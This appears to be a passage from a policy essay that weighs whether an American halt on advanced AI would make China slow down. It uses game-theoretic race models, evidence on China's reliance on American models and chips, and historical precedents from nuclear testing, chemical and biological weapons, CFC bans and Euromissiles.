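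Some Europeans then wanted to make the larger cut anyway. The Commission calculated in 2010 that the recession had lowered the yearly cost of the 20% target from €70 billion to €48 billion, and that a 30% cut would cost €81 billion. Ministers from Britain, France and Germany argued for 30%, but Poland, which relied heavily on coal, blocked attempts to go beyond 20%. EU emissions were about a quarter below their 1990 level by 2019 and more than 30% below it in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. Other countries therefore got most of the larger cut without meeting the EU's condition.

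Scholars have blamed the EU's broader strategy as well as the offer itself. Karin Bäckstrand and Ole Elgström argued in 2013 that the EU had gone to Copenhagen with unrealistic expectations, hoping to lead by example when its goals were far from those of the United States and China. It did better at the 2011 Durban conference, where it built an alliance with developing countries and acted partly as a mediator. In a 2012 study, Arild Underdal, Jon Hovi and colleagues doubted that conditional commitments could do much to break the deadlock in climate talks.

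The offer was also small. The extra ten percentage points came to a little over half a billion tonnes a year, about 1% of the world's emissions and roughly as much as China was adding each year at the time. Neither China nor the United States had much reason to change its energy policy for that. If they refused, they would still benefit from the 20% cut.

An American offer to halt advanced AI would be worth far more to China than the EU's offer to cut emissions by a further ten percentage points, so the failure at Copenhagen is weak evidence that China would ignore the American offer. The flaws in the EU's drafting are more relevant. If a conditional ban required "comparable" restraint from China and left Congress to decide afterwards what that meant, Beijing would have little idea what it had to do or whether the United States would respond.

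## Whether the rival slows down when the leader stops

Supporters and critics of a ban disagree first about how China would respond. Supporters expect China to slow down, because it would have less to fear and its companies would have fewer new American models to copy. Critics expect it to speed up, because it would have a chance to take the lead. People who want a conditional ban want to avoid relying on either prediction.

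### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two rivals' efforts **strategic complements** if each wants to do less when the other does less, and **strategic substitutes** if each wants to do more when the other does less.

Ann and Ben, the bakers, could respond to each other in either way. Their opening hours are complements, because if Ann opens an hour earlier to catch commuters, Ben will probably open earlier too, and if she goes back to her old hours, he can do the same. But if Ann bakes fewer loaves, some of her customers will go to Ben and he will bake more, which makes their loaves substitutes.

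In table B, racing is a complement, because China does whatever it expects the United States to do. In table A, China races either way. If racing were a substitute, the United States would be worse off than in either table, because China would hold back while American companies raced and start racing once they stopped. A country might respond this way if it were so far behind that it had given up.

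### When competing labs slow down together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Using more improves its chance of leading the market but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab.

The model has two rewards. The *stake*, *B*, is what a lab is worth if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. The *prize*, Π, is the extra value that goes only to the winner. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize three times the stake.

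Suppose *N* labs are level and one slows down a little. Gan shows that the others slow down too if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. For three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the baseline value of Π/*B*, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the other two. For two labs the threshold is 0, so a level rival slows down however small the prize is.

According to the formula in Gan's Appendix B, a month's head start is worth most when the contest is close. A competitor's slowdown therefore makes speed more valuable to a lab with poor odds of winning, because the contest gets closer, and less valuable to a lab that already has even odds, because the contest gets less close. A lab that is more likely to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is another reason to slow down. So if two rivals are evenly matched, neither gains by speeding up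 when the other slows down.

But China is behind. By the same formula, a follower speeds up when the leader slows down slightly if the follower's chance of winning is below 1/(1 + √(1 + Π/*B*)). In the baseline, that threshold is one third. The table applies Gan's baseline numbers to followers with different chances of winning.

| Follower's chance of the prize | What arriving a month earlier adds to its expected payoff, through better odds |
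|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 33% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

If China starts with a 20% chance of winning the race, it has slightly more reason to hurry when American companies slow down somewhat, but less when they slow down a lot. If they stop for good, China has nobody left to beat and can take its time. A follower with only a 5% chance would respond much more strongly to a partial slowdown, because its reward for speed could almost triple. So the critics' fear fits a partial American slowdown better than a complete and lasting halt.

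Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three labs cuts its research to almost nothing. The other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule held all three labs to the same low level of research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

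Even that reduction comes mostly from the restrained lab itself. Under Gan's assumptions, the risk would have fallen to about 61% if the other two labs had carried on as before, so their response removes only about 4 more percentage points. They do not slow down further because they are still racing each other. China also has several competing AI companies, including Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek. An American ban would leave them racing each other too, unless Beijing restrained them.

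This model describes labs inside one country, uses illustrative numbers, and needs some adjustment to apply to governments. A lab that loses the contest keeps its stake, but a country that loses might fall under its rival's control. The model can represent this with a stake much smaller than the prize. If the prize were 99 times the stake, a follower would slow down along with the leader as long as its own chance of winning was above about 9%. In this model, fear of domination therefore makes a follower more likely to match the leader's pace.

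Perceived danger matters more, because the labs in Gan's model slow down out of a belief that fast development could destroy them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the three labs race at least as hard as in the baseline, even when speed doesn't improve their odds of winning, because they want the benefits sooner. Chinese leaders who thought the danger was that small would have little reason to slow down just because the Americans had dropped out.

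### How bad a disaster has to look

Roussel and colleagues model two countries to find how bad a loss of control must be before pausing serves a country's own interest. In the model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. A country that pauses progresses more slowly but can still win, and it takes enough care to avoid that risk entirely.

Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version of the model, losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 0. An uncontrolled superintelligence reduces each country's payoff by *C*, which can be larger than 1.

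If the countries are level and both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. When both are fairly confident that superintelligence can be built, racing against a rival that has paused raises a country's chance to about 82%. For a follower that would have only a 20% chance if both paused, racing raises it to 53%. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how large *C* has to be before each country would rather pause.

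| | Leader with an 80% chance | Level countries | Follower with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pauses if the other pauses** | 0.04 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| **Pauses even if the other races** | 2.9 | 8.9 | 14.8 |

If *C* is below the first number in a column, that country races whatever its rival does, as in table A. If *C* is between the two numbers, it does what its rival does, as in table B. If *C* is above the second number, it stops whether or not its rival has a ban.

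The follower's numbers are much higher. With *C* at 2 for both governments, the United States would pause if it expected China to pause, but China would race either way, so an American ban would leave China racing alone. If both put *C* at 5, China would follow an American pause. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would put *C* far above 5, while someone who imagines a very large industrial accident might put it below 3.

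The threshold also depends on how bad it is to come second. If coming second safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the follower would match a pause once *C* reached 1.9 rather than 3.1. A credible American promise to share the benefits of advanced AI might therefore make it easier to persuade China to pause, at least in this model.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But most of this evidence comes from Western scientists and voters, so it is a poor guide to what Xi Jinping believes. They also mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

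In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing does them more good than harm. If that is true of China, table A is the better description for now.

In the model, a country that pauses can still win, but under an unconditional ban the United States could not. China could then develop superintelligence as carefully as it liked and be certain to win, since nobody else would be competing. It would have no reason to race or to stop. Gan's model similarly implies that development would slow but not stop. When speed no longer affects who wins, the three labs take 55 months to finish a stretch of development that takes them 18 months when racing.

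Both models therefore suggest that China would slow down without halting. That would make an accident less likely, but whether China would prefer it to a joint halt depends on whether its leaders think extra care would work. They will prefer to continue alone if they expect that five unhurried years would let them build a superintelligence that obeys them, and they will prefer a joint halt if they think nobody can control one, however long they take. Many supporters of a ban hold the second view, but it helps their case only if China's leaders hold it too.

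### What China takes from American AI

China might also slow down because its companies cannot keep up the pace without American help. Current estimates put them only months behind. On December 3, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable Chinese model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These estimates do not cover models that labs have not released.

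The gap may soon grow. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports that the US government and American AI companies are cracking down on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

One of these methods is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

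Chinese AI companies also get computing power by renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for much of this renting. People familiar with the companies' plans said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely.

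These accounts come from unnamed people, and the companies may have reasons to exaggerate or play down their difficulties. They still offer a rare look at what happens when Chinese developers have less American AI to copy. Z.AI is late, but in the same week it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

*America First*, a Substack essay written after Moonshot released Kimi K3, asks whether the United States could slow the whole world's progress by slowing its own. It argues that if Chinese companies mainly copy public American models, they might keep up with the leaders but could not overtake them, so Washington would not need a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and notes that Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use, so their progress is not all imitation.

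Copying also helps the follower most at the beginning of an American halt. Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models that existed when the ban began, and would have to rely entirely on their own research only after matching those models. The ban might therefore have little effect on their pace for the first few months and a larger effect later.

But a ban could also help China get more advanced chips. American AI companies buy or rent a large share of the world's supply, and a ban would leave many of those chips idle. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already looking for American clients to replace the Chinese ones they expect to lose. If they lost the American clients too, their owners and Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for permission to serve China. A ban would slow China much more reliably if Congress kept the chip controls in place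 despite Beijing's objections.

The controls also encourage China to become independent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can sell them under licence, because they were trying to build their own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that they were "probably many years behind". Bessent helps run the policy, so he is not a neutral judge, but few people dispute that China is well behind in making chips.

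### Human control of nuclear weapons

The models and chip figures concern what China would want to do and could do. There is also a small record of what it did when Americans accepted or proposed limits on AI. The longest case in that record concerns nuclear weapons.

In the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. The American promise did not depend on China, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

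China did not at first commit to human control of nuclear weapons. In September 2024, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a non-binding document that included it. China attended but did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

Two months later Xi Jinping met President Biden in Lima. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", Reuters reported in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China's official summary of the meeting echoed the point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

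The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 extends to all major military operations. But unlike the Lima statement, it is known only from his account, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In this case the United States restrained itself first, and China later agreed to the same restraint. The American promise may well have helped, because American diplomats were asking China only for what their own government had already promised, so Beijing had less reason to suspect a trick.

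But the promise was clearly not enough, because almost two years after the United States made it, China turned down the Seoul text. The setting had changed by Lima, where Xi could make a joint statement with the American president instead of adding his name to a list of 60 countries, and he may have preferred that. No one can say how much the promise contributed without knowing what Xi would have said if the United States had not made it in 2022.

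The promise also didn't require either government to give up anything it wanted, and neither could have gained much by breaking it alone. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the agreement was not prompted by an imminent plan in either country to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He called it "a good place to start", according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would require China to give up something that might make it the most powerful country in the world.

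Bessent told CNBC that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said that American labs needed to keep their lead. The nuclear case is therefore reasonable evidence that China will accept a limit on how it uses AI once the United States has accepted one, but poor evidence that China would stop developing more capable AI.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

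Dario Amodei's September 12 call for a slowdown tested a limit on AI development itself, but only as a proposal. In the same essay, he asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proposing an AI slowdown "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

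Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked three Chinese researchers for their views. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei admits that pacing AI will eventually require Chinese cooperation, but wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

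Beijing objected mainly to the chip controls and the motive behind them. Because Amodei's essay proposed both the controls and a slowdown, Beijing's reply can't show how it would have answered a slowdown alone. The proposal was also easy to dismiss because it came from a private citizen and didn't halt any AI development. China had not yet seen the sacrifice that supporters of a ban think would convince it.

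The reply is still a warning to supporters of the American bill, because the bill also pairs a halt with export controls. Beijing could describe the combination as another attempt to hold China back, although it would have to explain why a country seeking technological hegemony had shut down its own leading companies.

Less than two weeks after the quarrel, Xi visited Washington and told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists the visit's results, describes the new AI dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and mentions no limit on development.

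Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the two presidents agreed to start the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. That was before Amodei's essay, so he can't take credit for it. The September list filled in details of the May plan.

In public, Xi now sounds keener on limits than Trump does. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Xi's position is an easy one to take because China is behind, and any rule that slowed both countries' companies would give China's a chance to catch up. But it also gives American negotiators something to hold him to, since he would have to explain why China was carrying on if the United States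 did halt.

### What would settle the question

Chinese companies' dependence on American AI is the easiest part to measure. *America First* suggests estimating how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from public American models. The crackdown on distillation and rented chips will provide a rough test. If the gap between American and Chinese models grows from about three months to nine or more by the middle of 2027, Chinese progress probably depended heavily on American help, and an American halt that kept the controls would slow it. If the gap stays near three months, Chinese companies can probably continue on their own.

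That test would show what China can do, but its intentions are harder to observe. The best evidence would be Beijing giving up an advantage by restraining its own companies, such as by ordering one to postpone a powerful model that was ready for release. The delays at Z.AI don't count, because the company wanted to move faster and couldn't. Chinese officials' private estimates of the chance of losing control of AI would also help, because both models depend heavily on them, but Washington would have trouble getting honest ones.

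The United States could also halt for a fixed time and watch whether China slows down. A pause of 60 to 90 days, the wait that Amodei wants the law to require after each major training run, would be too short to reveal much. Large training projects take months to plan, and China would expect American companies to resume before it had changed course. A year-long pause would reveal more but would use up most or all of the current lead.

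An easier experiment would be to separate the two halves of Amodei's proposal. Washington could offer to relax some chip controls in return for a slowdown in China that American inspectors could check. If Beijing showed interest, that would suggest it objected in September mainly to the controls. If it refused even to discuss the terms, the critics' view of China would look stronger. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but Trump has said nothing in public to suggest he will make such an offer.

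## What earlier bans and build-ups did before a treaty was signed

The United States has never halted AI development, so nobody has seen how China would respond. But governments have restrained themselves in other fields before negotiating, and their rivals' responses are on record. In five of the six cases below, the United States gave something up before it had a treaty. In the sixth, it and its allies threatened to deploy new missiles.

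### Nuclear tests

In 1992 Congress passed a conditional ban on nuclear tests. The law stopped American tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 over the next three years, mainly to check that existing weapons were safe and reliable. It also required the government to pursue a treaty ending tests everywhere. The permanent part, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), prohibited underground tests after September 30, 1996, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the ban would end.

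Two other countries had already stopped nuclear testing. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a Soviet halt in October 1991, and President François Mitterrand announced a French one in April 1992. According to UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban treaty, Gorbachev had also stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed a year and a half later, in February 1987.

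By 1992 the Cold War was over and Congress was more willing to respond. George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader and one of the law's sponsors, hoped to strengthen the Russians who already wanted to stop. He said a halt to nuclear testing would help President Boris Yeltsin "against the military men who would resurrect the Russian nuclear arsenal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*.

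Opponents of the ban did much to shape the clause that let a foreign test end the American halt. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* records that an earlier House version would have let only a test by a former Soviet republic end it. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium*, Graham (2021) recalls that the Senate sponsors also began with Russia alone, then widened the clause to any nation as a concession to the White House. Graham, who ran the US arms control agency in 1993, says White House officials hoped a Chinese test would free them from the ban. President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the law a month before an election, as part of a spending bill that included money for a particle accelerator in Texas.

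Most of President Clinton's national security officials wanted him to use the 15 tests. Graham argued that testing would wreck American hopes of making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995, because countries without nuclear weapons saw a test ban as part of that bargain. On July 3, 1993, Clinton extended the halt. He also warned that if another nation tested, he would direct the Energy Department to prepare for American tests and would ask Congress to approve them.

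By early September, American intelligence was certain that China was about to test, and Clinton's senior advisers met to decide whether to change course. Graham remembers Les Aspin, the defence secretary, saying, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do!" Everyone agreed. China tested on October 5. The White House then told the Energy Department to prepare for possible tests in 1994, but the United States never held any.

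China ignored the warning, and the United States chose not to carry out its threat to resume testing. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Von Hippel (2019), who supported the halt, describes a memo he wrote soon after joining the White House science office. He argued that if the United States tested, Russia and Britain would too, which would endanger the 1995 conference. The officials responsible for carrying out the threat expected that doing so would leave them worse off.

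The effect on Russia and France is harder to judge. UNIDIR's history argues that the American law made both countries prolong halts that neither had meant to last. A leaked memo from February 1992 showed that Yeltsin was willing to resume testing, but he backed down after campaigners publicised it, several months before the American law passed. *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* (Medalia, 2003) notes that Mitterrand promised in January 1993 not to test for as long as the United States and Russia also refrained. But his successor, Jacques Chirac, held six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, although neither country had resumed testing. Medalia lists seven Chinese tests from October 1993 to July 1996, and von Hippel counts eight.

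The American halt to nuclear testing changed who was under pressure. Stephen Ledogar, the chief US negotiator, said in an oral history published by ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, that during the talks "the pressure was really on France and China to stop testing". Much of it came from countries without nuclear weapons, which had leverage because the nuclear powers wanted their votes to make the non-proliferation treaty permanent. They agreed to make it permanent on May 11, 1995, in a package that called for a test ban by 1996, but China tested again four days later.

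Still, China and France both stopped testing in 1996. SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* credits worldwide condemnation. France stopped early, after six of the eight tests that Chirac had announced, as Medalia records. But China said in June that it would hold one more test before stopping, and held it in July, so it may have been ready to stop anyway. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September by 158 votes to 3. Clinton signed it, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty is still not in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

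On May 11, 1998, India announced three nuclear tests, which met the condition in the American law. India held two more tests that week, and Pakistan tested at the end of the month. Under the law's wording, the ban on American tests ended less than 20 months after it began, although neither Russia nor China had openly tested. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* describes how Clinton imposed the economic and military sanctions that another law required. The United States has not tested since 1992, but since 1998 it has refrained by choice rather than because of the ban.

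The clause is still law. PolicyRisk's *§6121 Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) shows it in a new part of the US Code with the same wording and 1996 date. On a plain reading, it no longer forbids anything, because a foreign state has tested since then and the clause has no provision for restoring the ban. An AI ban with a similar trigger would end permanently if a company in France, for example, built a prohibited system, even if China was complying fully.

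The clause also doesn't say who decides whether a foreign test has happened. Specifying this seemed unnecessary in 1992, when distant seismographs could record most tests. It would matter now, because American officials have accused Russia and China of conducting very small tests, including one at China's Lop Nur site in June 2020. The available monitoring data on that event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). President Trump has responded by threatening to test "on an equal basis".

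Even so, the United States gave up fairly little in 1992. It had conducted 1,054 tests, more than every other country combined, and had better computers for simulating new ones. The military didn't want to buy the safety devices that most of the 15 permitted tests would have checked. Von Hippel recalls the director of one weapons laboratory telling the energy secretary, in effect, that the laboratories could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing, which they did. If everyone stopped, the American advantage in test data would last. The American lead in AI would be much less secure, because other countries can copy published methods and study released models.

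### Anti-satellite weapons

Congress had written a more precise trigger seven years earlier. On September 13, 1985, an American fighter jet launched a missile that destroyed an old US research satellite. The Soviet Union had a cruder anti-satellite weapon, which it had last tested in 1982. In 1983 its leader, Yuri Andropov, had promised not to be the first to put such weapons in space, as long as other countries also refrained.

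At first Congress required only that the president certify, before testing a weapon against an object in space, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. Reagan did so on August 20, 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), and the test took place less than four weeks later. The condition didn't restrict him much, because he could meet it by describing his own intentions.

After the test, Congress cut off money for further tests against objects in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted such a test with a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. The law thus specified the rival, an act that American radar could observe, and who had to confirm it. Because the ban was a condition on spending, Congress had to keep renewing it.

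The Soviet Union did not test again. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own* reported that in April 1986 the Soviet press agency Novosti said an American test against a target in space would force the Soviet Union to end its moratorium. By then, each country was holding back on condition that the other did. The Pentagon cancelled the missile in 1988, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* attributes to rising costs and technical faults as well as arms control politics.

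The Soviet tests stopped three years before the ban, so the ban can't explain why they stopped. It may explain why they didn't start again, because the Reagan administration had planned more shots at targets in space, and Moscow had said it would feel free to resume testing if they went ahead.

No treaty followed. Congressional Democrats thought the administration wasn't trying hard enough to get one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*. According to a 1987 paper that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, the administration believed that the Soviet Union had the world's only working anti-satellite system and that the United States needed one to deter the Soviets from using theirs. Hunter writes in a history of the policy that Reagan officials also thought no anti-satellite treaty could be verified. If they would have refused any treaty,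 the ban was not the reason they didn't get one.

Reagan did complain more generally that Congress was restricting him in arms talks. In October 1986, days before he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, House Democrats kept the anti-satellite ban but dropped a proposed one-year ban on most American nuclear tests because he said it would weaken him at the summit. This suggests that even legislators who favoured restraint could be persuaded not to impose it just before a negotiation.

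A later American promise on the same subject was unconditional and less successful. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, the United States did so in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. In April 2022 the Biden administration promised to hold no more destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Dozens of countries, mostly American allies and partners, made the same promise. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on all countries to join them, but Russia and China voted against it.

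### Chemical weapons

The history of chemical weapons offers critics of unilateral restraint a good example. The United States stopped making them in 1969. In the 1970s the army asked for money to build a new kind, the binary weapon, which keeps two less dangerous chemicals apart until they mix in flight to form a nerve agent. Congress refused for about a decade. A 1975 law also prohibited production unless the president certified that it was essential to the national interest, a condition that did not depend on Soviet behaviour.

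Reagan signed the certificate in 1982, but the House still refused to fund production. In 1983 Vice President Bush broke two Senate ties in favour of production, but the House prevailed. Congress approved the funding in 1985 on the condition that final assembly not begin before October 1987. The army began assembling binary chemical shells that December.

The Soviet Union kept making chemical weapons through most of this period. In April 1987, Gorbachev announced that it had stopped. In August his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted short-notice inspections, which the United States had proposed in 1984 and Soviet negotiators had resisted. In June 1990 Gorbachev and Bush, who was by then president, agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each.

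Reagan's officials had argued that Moscow had no reason to bargain over weapons that Congress was already refusing to build. The dates fit their argument well. The Soviet Union did not visibly halt production during about 16 years of American restraint, but it did within two years of the vote to resume American production. The halt came before the first binary shell was ready, which would make sense if the threat of production was what mattered.

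But Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, and by 1987 he was making concessions on missiles and inspections as well. He wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West. He might have given up chemical production whatever Congress did, and no one can test whether he would have done so if Congress had kept refusing.

The earlier restraint was also a poor test of a firm ban. The Pentagon asked again every year for money to make new chemical weapons, so Soviet planners had good reason to think that production would eventually resume. The United States also kept about 30,000 tons of older chemical weapons.

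The 1990 agreement never took effect. The worldwide Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, replaced it. By then the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed that Soviet laboratories had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, while their government was negotiating.

### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would limit its research to defence. He made this decision without legislation and attached no condition about what other countries did. The army destroyed its stocks of these weapons.

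The Soviet Union had insisted that any agreement cover chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted one on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. In no other case here did a signed treaty follow so soon after the United States gave something up unconditionally.

Nixon thought the United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. They were slow and unpredictable, and the country had a more reliable deterrent in its nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire later quoted him as saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Nixon's advisers also worried that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By this reasoning, the United States was safer without biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept them.

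The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons and built many more. Around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it began a large secret expansion, much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

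Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed the American programme had continued in secret. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that US intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, apparently to make the Soviets waste money.

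The Soviet reaction to Nixon's ban on biological weapons weakens the hope that an AI ban would convince Beijing of American sincerity. Nixon announced the ban publicly and the army destroyed the weapons, but Soviet scientists who stood to benefit from believing that the American program continued still managed to believe it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that could have corrected them or exposed their own work. Chinese officials who wanted to continue AI development could likewise claim that an American ban was cover for a secret Pentagon project.

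Nixon could also risk being deceived, because nuclear weapons still protected the United States. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would let its owner overcome a nuclear power's defences. If they are right, a country that had given up superintelligence might have no such protection against a rival that cheated.

### Aerosol sprays

In the 1970s American companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to propel hairspray and deodorant out of cans. After scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, many customers stopped buying these sprays. In March 1978 federal agencies used powers Congress had already given them to ban almost all CFC sprays, and the ban did not depend on other countries.

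Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community, whose companies competed with American ones, did less. In 1980 it decided to cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 30% from the 1976 level and to stop adding production capacity. Its factories had so much spare capacity that they could still produce much more. Western Europe overtook the United States as the largest producer. World production began to rise again as companies used more CFCs in refrigerators, foam and electronics.

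When talks on a treaty became serious in the early 1980s, the American, Canadian and Nordic governments proposed that everyone ban CFCs in sprays, while the Europeans proposed that everyone cap production capacity. Each side was asking the other to do what it had already done, so neither was offering anything new. The resulting Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no limits on CFCs.

The United States had made its easiest cut, in sprays, in 1978 and could no longer offer it in negotiations. Any further American cuts would have been in uses with fewer substitutes, while European companies still had sprays to give up. This looks like the problem critics of an AI ban describe.

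Two years later, in September 1987, the same governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By then British scientists had reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and American companies had gone from opposing international limits to supporting them. DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support in 1986 because it expected more regulation at home and did not want to face it while its European competitors remained unregulated.

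The 1978 ban probably helped with this last step. It showed American producers that their government would restrict them alone, which gave them a reason to want the same rules for everyone. Members of Congress added to the pressure on Europe with bills to restrict imports from countries without similar controls. In his book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, described this threat as useful. The protocol itself restricted trade with countries that did not join.

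AI companies under an American ban might lobby in the same way for a treaty that bound their Chinese competitors, or they might lobby to repeal the ban. DuPont could expect to make money from substitutes for CFCs, but a company whose main project is superintelligence has no comparable product to sell if every country bans it.

### Missiles in Europe

In December 1979 NATO took the opposite approach, announcing that it would station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 while offering to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. The Soviet Union had been deploying a new missile, the SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads and could reach most of Western Europe. NATO governments made this decision without passing a law, and the number of missiles they deployed would depend on the talks.

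For several years it seemed to be failing. The Soviet Union roughly tripled its SS-20 force, to more than 400 launchers. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this kind, and Moscow refused. Millions of Europeans marched against the new weapons, so Soviet leaders could hope that NATO governments would back down. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983 anyway, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

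Soviet negotiators returned to the talks in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched.

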